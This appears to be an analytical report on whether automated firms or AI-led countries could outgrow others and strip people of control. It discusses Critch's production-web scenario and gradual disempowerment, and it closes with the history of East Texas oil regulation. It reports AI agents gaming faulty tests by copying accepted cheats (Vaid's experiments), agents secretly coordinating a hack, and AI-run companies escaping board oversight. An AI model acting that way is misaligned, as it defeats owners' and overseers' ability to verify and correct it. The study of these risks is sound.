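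Setting off immediately isn't necessarily the best strategy either. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources leaves at once for a destination 200 light-years away and gets there in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it also left at once, but it can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. To arrive first, it must spend between seven and about 40 years gathering resources. Sandberg assumes that nobody can seize a place that someone else has claimed, and points out that the richer group could have won by using the same strategy.

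Hanson and Sandberg differ mainly over how long each trip can be. Hanson assumes that seeds have to stop often, which gives selection many generations to act on. Sandberg's probes can travel between galaxies in one flight, so there are few generations. He still expects waste if rivals that can't travel any faster launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success, or if groups lose contact before agreeing on rules. Nobody knows yet which kind of travel will be possible.

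For a company on Earth, deferring payment works only if someone keeps the promise. People would have to live on little or nothing for ten years, and the managers would still have to want to pay them at the end. Backup copies and error-correcting codes can preserve a software instruction exactly, but the owners could rewrite it. Paying people a fixed amount from the start and deferring only the increases looks safer to me, though it would mean a one-time reduction in the company's size.

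### When slower companies can't copy faster ones

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the general version of the idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much. If it holds, good aims don't put anyone at a disadvantage, because everyone can use the same methods and differ only in what they do with the influence they gain. Christiano meant it as a premise for other arguments, and it can fail in several ways.

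The winning method may itself be harmful. Suppose a company stores its mining waste safely, so each set takes 4.2 tonnes instead of 4, while its rival dumps the waste in a river. The careful company grows at 0.66 instead of 0.70. It can't catch up later by dumping its own waste, because it is trying to keep the river clean. But the rival is only 1.4 times as large as the careful company even after growing a thousandfold.

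Caution can slow growth much more if it takes time. If the company spends a year checking every new mine before opening it, its growth falls from 0.70 to about 0.44, and a rival that skips the checks is ten times larger within nine years. When growth is this fast, safety rules that raise the cost of a mine hold a company back far less than rules that delay its opening. A regulator who wants careful companies to survive should therefore invest in quick inspections.

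A company that protects people also has something to lose. In the game of chicken on the aquifer, a company that doesn't care whether the wells run dry can threaten to expand regardless, and a company responsible for the nearby town will probably give way. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that people may also fail to copy a strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano worries that people might hand their resources to an AI with bad aims because it seems like a good idea at the time.

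An enforceable agreement can end an ordinary wasteful race, but a company that wants growth for its own sake may have no reason to sign one. Others can then only outgrow it, stop it from expanding, or prevent anyone from creating such a company. The last two require somebody with a lot of power over everyone else, and that power is itself dangerous.

Companies that never pay a dividend may be rare, since they have to find owners who don't mind. But a state-owned company, an endowment with a fixed aim, or software that nobody supervises could come close.

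### Competition can also reward cooperation

In nature, the most single-minded competitor often doesn't win, although the selection argument can be taken to mean that it always does. Thousands of plankton species coexist in a fairly uniform ocean even though they compete intensely for light and nutrients. As a species spreads, it creates opportunities for whatever eats it, infects it or lives on what it leaves behind, so its advantage shrinks. Similarly, when one company floods the market with steel, the relative value of copper and chips rises, and the company's growth slows unless it can make those too.

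Cooperation can also be a good way to compete. Suppose one company has 40% of all robots and three others have 20% each. The largest is stronger than any one rival but weaker than all three together. If it needs their parts, they can refuse to sell to it whenever it breaks an agreement. Human habits of fairness and reciprocity probably evolved partly because groups that kept their members from cheating did better. AI systems that deal with one another repeatedly might develop similar habits. They might cooperate more easily than people if they can inspect one another's software and remember every past deal.

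Competition preserves cooperation only when the parties have roughly similar power, meet repeatedly, gain from trade and can detect cheating. Automated companies might meet those conditions with one another while people do not. Someone with no ore, no shares and no useful skills has nothing to withhold, so companies that cooperate perfectly could still leave that person out. Competition may well preserve cooperation among companies, but that is weak evidence that it would preserve anything for people who own none of them.

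### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Unlike companies, countries can keep others out of their territory and have no government above them. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought examines whether a country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. Forethought describes its conclusions as tentative.

If every country grew at the same constant rate, their relative sizes would never change. The argument therefore depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more machine labour, which produces more output and better technology. Forethought uses a hyperbolic equation for this:

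*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose, for example, that two countries neither trade with nor copy each other. One starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40, and *k* is 1/600, so the larger country initially grows at 10% a year.

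| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In year 10 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so growth must hit some limit before then, and that limit largely determines each country's final share. The smaller country follows the same curve five years behind. If growth can't exceed 0.20 a year, the larger country ends up with 73% of their combined output. With a limit of 0.40, which is about the estimate for an electrified economy with construction delays, it gets 88%, and with a limit of 1.0 it gets 99%. The share rises with the limit because a five-year lead creates a much larger gap when an economy doubles every eight months than when it doubles every three and a half years.

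If the smaller countries trade freely with one another, they grow like a single large economy, so a country has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow them all. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks leadership in AI could lift it above half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. This is a single, weak precedent, since Britain began with a very small share and never came near half. A bloc could more plausibly outgrow the rest of the world, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

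The leader would also have to limit trade with the countries it wanted to outgrow, and no country makes everything it needs. Even with most of the world's output, the United States would have to replicate ASML's lithography machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought replies that if a sudden split cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a split to get a better deal. But this argument depends on a split hurting both sides equally, and a smaller bloc that controlled an essential machine might lose much less than the leader.

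Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to its argument. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. They can train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use, or buy a robot and take it apart. The leader's own companies would help them by competing to sell abroad. In Forethought's example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to build robots in existing factories. The robots then build more robots there, and much of the new industry ends up outside the United States.

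In the two-country example, copying shortens the smaller country's delay. If the delay falls from five years to one, the larger country's eventual share falls from 99% to 73%, even with growth of 1.0 a year. To preserve the full delay, a government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies for years. Forethought thinks this is most likely if a group of democracies extends its current controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind, or if a small group seizes power and tries to dominate everyone else.

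But copying a design doesn't provide the machines to build it. Trammell and Patel point out that poor countries have caught up by importing equipment for their underused workers to operate. If workers are no longer needed, poor countries lose that advantage, and relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. A country that is behind could still attract foreign investors, since an automated factory can be built almost anywhere, but the profits would go to its owners abroad. The spread of technology is therefore a better reason to expect that production will stay dispersed than that ownership will.

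Members of a bloc might also hesitate because they could be outgrown next. If 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought answers that a shared ideology or a binding commitment could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away. The first two answers rely on unusually durable promises, so the argument is more convincing for one country than for an alliance.

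### Claiming resources in space

When a leading country runs out of new technology and raw materials, its growth slows and others can catch up, as the second steel company does by filling its own site. The leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody else has claimed. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an enormous and lasting advantage.

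A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, particularly if others saw its missions and launched their own. Space would then preserve existing shares. Forethought thinks the first to arrive might be able to take nearly everything, but leaves this open. Even a proportional division could do lasting harm to followers, because a leader that temporarily had 90% of output when the claims were made could keep a 90% share permanently. The rules for claiming resources in space and on the seabed therefore matter more if countries settle them before anyone has a large lead.

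### Whether one company could outgrow everyone

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which it regards as unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It would then have to build more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns before a rival caught up. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would need to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

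That is about twelve times faster than the baseline estimate for a fully automated economy. If the company doubled in size every year, it would need to keep its monopoly for nearly nine years, even if no one else grew. Forethought later added that a company with AI well beyond AGI might double faster. A company would also be better than a country at keeping its technology to itself. But its factories would be on some government's territory throughout, and that government would have strong reason to intervene before the company became more powerful than the state.

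### The conditions for displacement

Displacement depends on whether differences in growth persist, whether the faster grower can reach the slower one's resources, and whether the slower one can respond.

| | Faster growers displace slower ones | Slower growers keep their place |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on people | A large share of output, rising with it | A small share, a fixed amount, or payment after expansion ends |
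| Room to grow | Many more doublings | Growth soon reaches a limit |
| Ore, land and energy | Go to whoever arrives first | Have secure owners |
| Return on new machines | Stays high however many there are | Falls as one company or product takes over |
| Technology | The leader keeps it secret | Others copy it quickly |
| Rivals and suppliers | Compete separately | Can act together |
| Rules | Bind only some of the companies | Bind all of them |

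Some conditions matter more than others. Secure ownership can protect a slow company even if most of the other conditions favour its rivals, provided the owner doesn't sell. A company that spends half its output and sells ore to pay its bills can still lose everything through voluntary trades. A rule that applies to everyone could remove the difference in growth. American law, for example, generally requires private foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals too. A 5% requirement would barely slow growth in a fully automated economy, because a foundation earning 70% a year could meet it and still double in about 13 months.

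On Earth, fast-growing resource companies will most likely take most of the market from companies that pay out a large part of their output. The fast growers would get the ore too only if governments left it unclaimed, sold it cheaply or failed to defend their title to it. The ore's owners can collect payment from whichever company wins, so they don't need a slow-growing company to survive.

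## Finding out who controls an economy of automated firms

Owning the ore protects people only if they could still refuse to sell it. A share register lists owners but doesn't show whether they could change anything, and that becomes hard to check once machines negotiate the contracts, keep the accounts and run the power stations.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal can't be something that would happen anyway, so a shareholder who wants the steel company to grow isn't in control of it if it would grow regardless. Achieving a goal also takes a working loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. Control also depends on the level, so a company's owners might control its dividends without controlling where it digs.

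### Four links to trace

Investigators can find out who controls an automated company by tracing who owns it, who has the right to make its decisions, who has information about it and who can stop its production, and by looking in each case for a person who could still change the outcome.

Ownership is the easiest thing to look up. The chain of funds behind the steel company should end with people, but it might end with an endowment whose aim nobody can change. If it ends with people, they can test their ownership by voting to raise the payout from 5% of output to, say, 50%. If they receive the steel, their ownership is real. Receiving 5% when they ask for it is weaker evidence, because a manager trying to keep the owners quiet would hand over that much too.

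*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the human owners of "A-corps", which are corporations run by AI systems, won't be inclined to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own aims. That is probably true, but owners can object only to spending they know about.

Decision rights are harder to trace because owners routinely delegate them. Corporate law encourages owners to leave a business to managers, who can adapt when something unexpected happens. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that owners could also leave the monitoring to machines, and that in some fields full automation without human oversight may become efficient and common. A company without human managers may therefore still be under its owners' control, as long as they can reclaim a decision soon enough. At a growth rate of 0.70 a year, the steel company grows by 19% between quarterly board meetings, compared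 with 1.3% for a company growing at 0.05 a year. The steel company's board would have to meet about once a week to see as little change between meetings.

The test for information is whether anyone can learn what the company is doing without relying on its own software. If ten people can read a tenth of its contracts today, then after ten years of growth at 0.70 a year they could read about one in 11,000. A random sample of that many contracts would still reveal a fault that affects one contract in twenty, however large the company had become, but it would almost certainly miss a single contract giving up the company's rights to the mine.

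Many people may be able to stop a company's production. A grid operator can cut its electricity, for example, and a railway can refuse to carry its ore. How much control this gives them depends on how much they would lose by doing it. A threat to close a steel plant is credible if the region has three months of steel in stock and new managers could restart the plant within a month. The threat is less credible if the company also supplies most of the region's electricity, because a minister who signed the closure order would also shut down hospitals.

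One working link can be enough. A government that owns no shares can close a mine, provided it knows there is a reason to.

### The production web, step by step

Andrew Critch described an economy that loses these links one after another in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he published in 2021. The first version of his story goes like this:

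1. Software companies sell tools that analyse a business and recommend decisions. Managers discover that the tools can run their departments directly.
2. Companies that don't use the tools fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts them. Some companies replace even their chief executives.
3. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and trade more and more with one another. Between them they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, which is enough to make them a self-sufficient production web.
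4. One of the companies develops a similar tool for engineers. Within a few years, software and robots replace the remaining workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose their paper trail.
6. Goods are cheap and plentiful. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. Antitrust cases fail because the courts look for harm to consumers and find low prices.
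7. People eventually agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down.
8. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

People give up decision rights in the first four steps, lose information in the fifth and sixth, and lose the power to stop production in the seventh. Nobody ever seizes the companies, and the boards still exist at step 6. The fifth step is the least convincing for a resource company because, although digital currency can hide a payment, a government can count ore trains and measure a power station's output without seeing any accounts.

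In a second version, the companies automate engineering before management, and the story ends the same way. In a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries do the same or lose importance. By the time anyone wants to shut the companies down, doing so would mean a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

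The fourth version takes about two years. Within 150 days, software organisations that trade in a new currency make deals with almost every major company, and one of these organisations gives people free houses and food. In the second year, three of them cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory produces five more a day, so their number doubles about every nine hours. The baseline estimate of the doubling time for a fully automated economy is about a year, nearly a thousand times longer. This version illustrates how gifts could win public consent, but its timetable needs technology far beyond anything in the growth estimates.

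### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch varies the story to show that the ending stays the same. He calls the cause a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue whichever actor fills each role. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

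In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. If one board restores human approval of every contract, its company loses orders to faster companies and total production hardly changes. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, such as a thermostat's, because it corrects departures from the trend. He therefore recommends giving each AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside, and also reducing the competitive pressure itself. He considers both remedies valuable and probably necessary.

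The argument relies on companies adopting whatever is most efficient. One reader of the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel. Most firms have adopted AI slowly so far, which supports the objection. But the objection matters less in the growing part of the economy, because a few efficient companies could expand there while others stay inefficient.

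### Would shareholders lose a company that works for them?

Paul Christiano, who set out the strategy-stealing assumption, objected in the comments that the story depends on AI systems failing to do what their owners want. A company that works for its shareholders will also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it can. But it will then pay the proceeds to its shareholders, and he couldn't see at what point in the story it would stop doing so. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which Christiano took to mean that the companies are misaligned. He also expected owners who spend a little of their income to fall behind very slowly, like the steel company that gives 1% to people.

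Critch replied with a story about a board. At first, an automated chief executive checks in with the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the members want but slows the company down. The board then tells the chief executive to act without checking in. The chief executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop, partly because of antitrust law. So the owners choose each step away from oversight.

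Critch also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. If each of a hundred companies in a supply chain preserves 99% of what the previous one wanted, only 37% remains at the end. This calculation puts a number on Alexander's worry about drift. It assumes that the errors accumulate and that nobody corrects them along the way. An owner who can see the final result and change it doesn't need to fix the errors at all hundred companies.

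Christiano was not persuaded. In his view, standard examples of misalignment include a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants, and one that takes somebody's property and doesn't return it on request. An aligned chief executive could act quickly all year and still hand over the steel when the owners asked for it.

Another participant suggested that the two men disagreed about how difficult the check-ins are. That matters because the steel company's growth depends on how long reviews take. If the board's review delays every new set of machines by a month, growth falls from 0.70 to 0.66 a year. After ten years, the company is two-thirds the size of a rival that skips the reviews, a gap most owners could accept. If reviews take a year, as in the earlier example of safety checks on new mines, the rival is more than ten times larger.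 Only slow reviews therefore give Critch's boards a strong reason to give up oversight. Anthropic wrote in August that institutions where AI agents outcompete people on speed or cost will become agent-only.

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, made a different objection, that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if honest AI advisers warned their leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. Governments like these regulate companies, and invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They are also rich enough to bear the cost of a slowdown and stay ahead of smaller rivals. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion.

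Critch put the chance of a fatal race between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also agreed that competition could lead people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom, but he doubted that the scenario could happen without such systems.

Shulman has the better argument about extinction, since it is hard to imagine several governments ignoring a credible warning of their own deaths. His argument is weaker against the earlier steps. A government told that a policy will reduce its influence over industry by 2% a year has no emergency to respond to, and its economy is booming.

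### Whether owners keep what they own

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from company boards to voters and consumers. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to do the work. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and loyal, whatever its leaders would prefer.

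AI that replaces workers removes the second reason and weakens the first. Where a market or government already rewards something harmful, AI may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did. The damage can spread as companies use their wealth to change laws in ways that make them wealthier. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

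Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live well on a small share of a much larger economy while machines direct the rest. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need. The first could lead to the second, since people with a small share may have no way to defend it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the paper's economic conclusion doesn't follow. Human wages may disappear, but people will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of computing, because companies can quickly add computing capacity. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them. For example, if AI systems earn 60 out of a total income of 100 and people earn the other 40 from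 capital, a 50% tax on the AI systems' earnings would raise people's total to 70.

On this view, a small number of people will probably end up with nearly all the economic power. The notes include a guess that an outcome where alignment is solved but everyone still loses control is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Another question in the notes is why the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies couldn't agree to stop once honest advisers had told them what was happening.

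Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied in the comments that shares and taxes work only if the state enforces them. He also doubted that ordinary investors could keep pace by owning a broad index of companies while new technology transformed the economy. Income can also belong to someone who has no say over it. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, though today's king has almost none of the control over customs duties that medieval kings had.

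The comparison with kings only partly supports Kulveit. It shows that a title can outlast the control that came with it, but it fits a transfer of power among people at least as well as a loss of power by everyone. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, and that power went to Parliament, which consists of people.

His point about enforcement is stronger. A government that ruins its workers today loses their taxes and their work, but it would lose neither by confiscating shares from people who did no work. The law could be the same in both cases while the government had much less reason to obey it. The reply in the notes, that living on dividends would change nothing because people already depend completely on the state to protect their income, doesn't account for this difference.

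Kulveit also expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, even against the wishes of its formal leaders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why those leaders wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. That is a fair question about a president, but less so about a citizen or a small shareholder, who has formal rights without access to the systems' instructions.

The notes also give their most convincing version of the argument, in which competition forces people to use AI systems that aren't power-hungry but serve their users poorly. These systems return a little value and divert more than 99% of resources to their own aims. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and companies sell them AI that confirms those beliefs. The notes describe this scenario as coherent but not very likely. It would defeat the argument that owners keep control because they keep the income,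 since most of the income would never reach them.

### What prices would tell the machines to make

Two models from 2026 help show when income would reach people and when it wouldn't. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which no human works or manages anything. The economy's purpose is to maximise consumption weighted by market price, so a product counts for more if people will pay more for it. McAllester uses a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to ask whether a central plan or competing companies would serve that purpose better.

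A small example with invented prices shows how the theorem works. Nature supplies 100 tonnes of ore a year, and making 1 tonne of steel takes 2 tonnes of ore. A car takes 1 tonne of steel, and people will pay $10,000 for it. A house frame takes 2 tonnes, and people will pay $16,000. The best plan is to make 50 cars, worth $500,000, because the same steel would make 25 house frames worth only $400,000.

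Competing companies can reach the same plan as a central planner if each material has the right price. Here, those prices are $10,000 a tonne for steel and $5,000 for ore. The steelworks then pays $10,000 for the ore in each tonne of steel and breaks even, as does the carmaker. A company that made house frames would lose $4,000 on each one, so none does. By Kantorovich's theorem, a plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change would improve it, exactly when there are prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process could make a profit. So a decentralised automated economy can pursue the same ends as a central plan.

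Every company in the example breaks even, so the whole $500,000 goes to whoever owns the ore. Alexander's loop of steel and robots would also fail in this example if it never sold anything to people, because it would have to pay $5,000 for each tonne of ore with no income from consumers. It could survive only if it owned the ore or if somebody paid for growth for its own sake. This supports focusing on who owns the inputs.

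The economy might not serve everyone. McAllester compares purchases to votes and points out that the rich have more of them. If the ore's owner will pay $10,000 for a car and a thousand other people can pay only $9,000 each, firms build the owner's car first. McAllester suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but sets questions of fairness aside.

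The result also describes an economy that has fixed technology and has already reached its best plan. A real economy would have to reach that plan by repeatedly measuring prices and adjusting production, and McAllester leaves open whether its aims could drift along the way. The theorem covers only small changes, so an economy could satisfy it and still miss a much better plan.

### When output booms and capital shrinks

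McAllester's prices reflect what people will pay for, which is a good guide to what they want only if they can tell what they are getting. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their model around cases in which they can't. Machine work keeps getting cheaper, while checking it takes human time and experience. Companies then find it profitable to use AI agents whose work nobody has checked. Some of that work passes every test and still fails to do what people intended. Catalini and colleagues call it "counterfeit utility" and measure it as

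*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*

*L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people can verify, and *τ* is how closely the agents follow human intentions, with 1 being perfect. If either *τ* or *s* is 1, nothing leaks away. Otherwise, *X* uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested:

change in capital = *Y* − *C* − *X* − wear

Here *Y* is measured output and *C* is human consumption. The table gives an example with invented numbers. At first, people can check 60 of the 100 units of work that agents do. The agents then multiply tenfold while the number of checkers stays the same. In the last column, the agents also follow human intentions less closely.

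| | At the start | Ten times the agents | Ten times the agents, and less aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by agents | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share checked | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| Alignment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Counterfeit work | 4 | 94 | 235 |
| Measured output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Human consumption | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Wear | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Change in capital | +16 | +106 | −35 |

In the last column, consumption and measured output are both ten times higher, but the economy is using up its capital. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a Hollow Economy. They expect it to end in a sudden shock, because the damage stays hidden until something unusual happens. At the steel company, the hidden damage might come from a robot crew that meets its targets by skipping inspections of a waste dam.

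Using AI to check AI may not help if the checker has the same blind spots. Suppose agents make a serious mistake in 1% of jobs. If a checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, one job in a thousand goes wrong unnoticed. If it shares the agents' blind spots and misses nine-tenths, nine in a thousand do, but the company may still report that it checked everything. Human checkers could also become scarcer, because people usually learn to judge work by doing it, and companies would have automated the junior jobs.

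The model shows how a boom could hide a loss of capital, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is. The result depends on *τ* and *s*, which nobody has measured for a whole economy. A resource company should have less counterfeit output than a software company, since a buyer can weigh steel and test its strength. The greater danger is slow or rare failures, such as poor maintenance and polluted groundwater. Catalini and colleagues think society can avoid the Hollow Economy if it expands its capacity to check work as fast as the work itself grows. In the table's second column, keeping the checked share at 60% would cut counterfeit work from 94 to 40.

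### Cheating that spreads without a leader

Both Critch's process and the Hollow Economy assume that bad conduct can become common without anyone organising it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. It could submit honest code that failed, report the fault, or, against its instructions, write code designed only to pass the test.

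In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record showed only honest work, 4% cheated. When it showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% did. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who saw them in the record still went on to cheat.

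Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each. No agent had authority over the others, and each saw only the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%.

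This is limited evidence for the production web. Every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The agents may have copied it because its acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed, or because it was the only working solution they had seen. They also weren't competing for customers, so the results don't show that a market would favour cheats. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

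The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. That counts against the strongest reading of Critch's idea, in which it doesn't matter who fills each role. But testing one agent at a time would have missed most of the cheating by the other models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws a similar lesson from real cases, that safety properties of single agents often don't carry over to groups. In one of those cases, a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

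The experiments suggest that companies could take the simple precaution of replacing automated managers between jobs. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so replacement removed most of the effect. However, someone must still have the power to order the replacement.

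## What national regulation of oil, fisheries and powerful companies shows

Governments can usually close a mine or dismiss a company's managers, but they have often taken years to do it. In each of these cases, a single country had legal authority over the resource or the company, so it could act without negotiating a treaty. The cases differ in what drove the expansion, which rule the government tried, how long the rule took to work and what it cost.

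### The East Texas oil field

In most countries the state owns the oil underground. In the United States it usually belongs to whoever owns the land above it, but oil flows, and one reservoir can lie under hundreds of farms. American courts responded with the *rule of capture*, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. A company that left its oil in the ground could lose it to a neighbour's well, so companies drilled quickly.

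*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes the waste that followed. Gas and water press on the oil in a reservoir and push it up the wells. If companies extract the oil too quickly, the pressure drops and much of it stays underground. A federal board estimated in the 1920s that competing companies recovered 20% to 25% of a field's oil, and that controlled production could recover 85% to 90%. The higher figure looks optimistic even today, but the companies were clearly wasting oil. They also drilled unnecessary wells. On the Hendrick field in West Texas, they drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 each, when one for every 80 acres would have been enough.

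In October 1930 a prospector found the largest oil field then known, in East Texas. Thousands of small operators rushed there, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. Humble, a large oil company, offered to build a pipeline and buy oil fairly from everyone if the operators pooled their land into 20-acre units. They refused and kept drilling as the price fell from over a dollar a barrel to a few cents. Expanding was close to a dominant strategy for them because, once an operator had paid for a well, selling the oil for even five cents a barrel was better than letting a neighbour have it.

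The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated the state's oil, tried *prorationing*: it set a production limit for the whole field and divided it among the producers. Opponents immediately got a court to block its first East Texas order, in April 1931. The commission employed only one engineer and no geologists, and some of its inspectors took bribes. That summer a federal judge ruled that the commission could prevent physical waste but couldn't limit production to support the price. By August oil was selling for as little as two cents a barrel. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, 1,200 producers met and asked the governor to declare martial law. He sent 1,100 soldiers, who shut down the field by noon the next day.

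The commission then allowed production to restart under a new limit, and the price jumped to 85 cents. The higher price made cheating more profitable, and operators sold "hot oil", produced above their quotas, across state lines. In February 1932 a judge overturned martial law, and during that year, according to *The Oil Wars*, court injunctions suspended all 19 of the commission's production orders. In November the Texas legislature let the commission limit production to market demand. The price rose from 10 cents back to 85, but by May 1933 it had fallen to four cents, and saboteurs were blowing up pipelines.

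Texas could punish oil producers but had trouble stopping their oil from leaving the state. Ernest Thompson, one of the state's three commissioners, explained why at a hearing published as the US Senate Committee on Finance's *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937). The commission first checked individual wells, but found this impossible once there were five or six thousand. It then told railways and pipelines to carry only oil with papers showing which well it came from. The railways pointed out that Texas would fine them $1,000 a day for carrying oil without papers, while federal regulators would fine them $1,000 for refusing it.

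Only Congress could resolve that conflict. In 1933 it gave the president power to ban interstate shipments of hot oil, but the Supreme Court struck this down because Congress had set no policy for him to follow. Congress passed a replacement in February 1935, 46 days after the ruling. Under the new law, summarised in *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935* (Jasinski, 2010), anyone who shipped above-quota oil to another state risked a $2,000 fine and six months in prison. Railways could now refuse oil without a certificate. A federal office in the field issued the certificates, and the checks cost about a tenth of a cent per barrel.

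Figures in Ralston (1936), *Development and Production in the East Texas District*, imply that illegal oil averaged about 36,000 barrels a day in 1935. By the end of the year the estimate was 20,500 barrels a day, less than 5% of legal production, and the price had stayed at a dollar a barrel all year. So it took nearly four and a half years after the field was discovered to get a rule that worked.

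The rule did save oil. In 15 days of nearly uncontrolled production in spring 1933, the field yielded 12 million barrels and its pressure fell by 65 pounds per square inch. Over the following three and a half years, it yielded 526 million barrels with about the same loss of pressure. Thompson told the senators that experts had doubled their estimate of the recoverable oil, from two billion barrels to four billion. He was defending his own programme, but the field has since produced more than five billion barrels.

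### What the quotas cost

The commission based quotas mainly on the number of wells. This appealed to small companies, which could drill more wells to get a larger share. As they drilled, the commission had to cut the allowance for each well, from 225 barrels a day in September 1931 to 37 by the end of 1932. Libecap and Wiggins cite a congressional committee's finding that the rules contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells, which cost $26,000 each, or about $600 million in all. Engineers testified that 3,000 wells could have drained the whole field.

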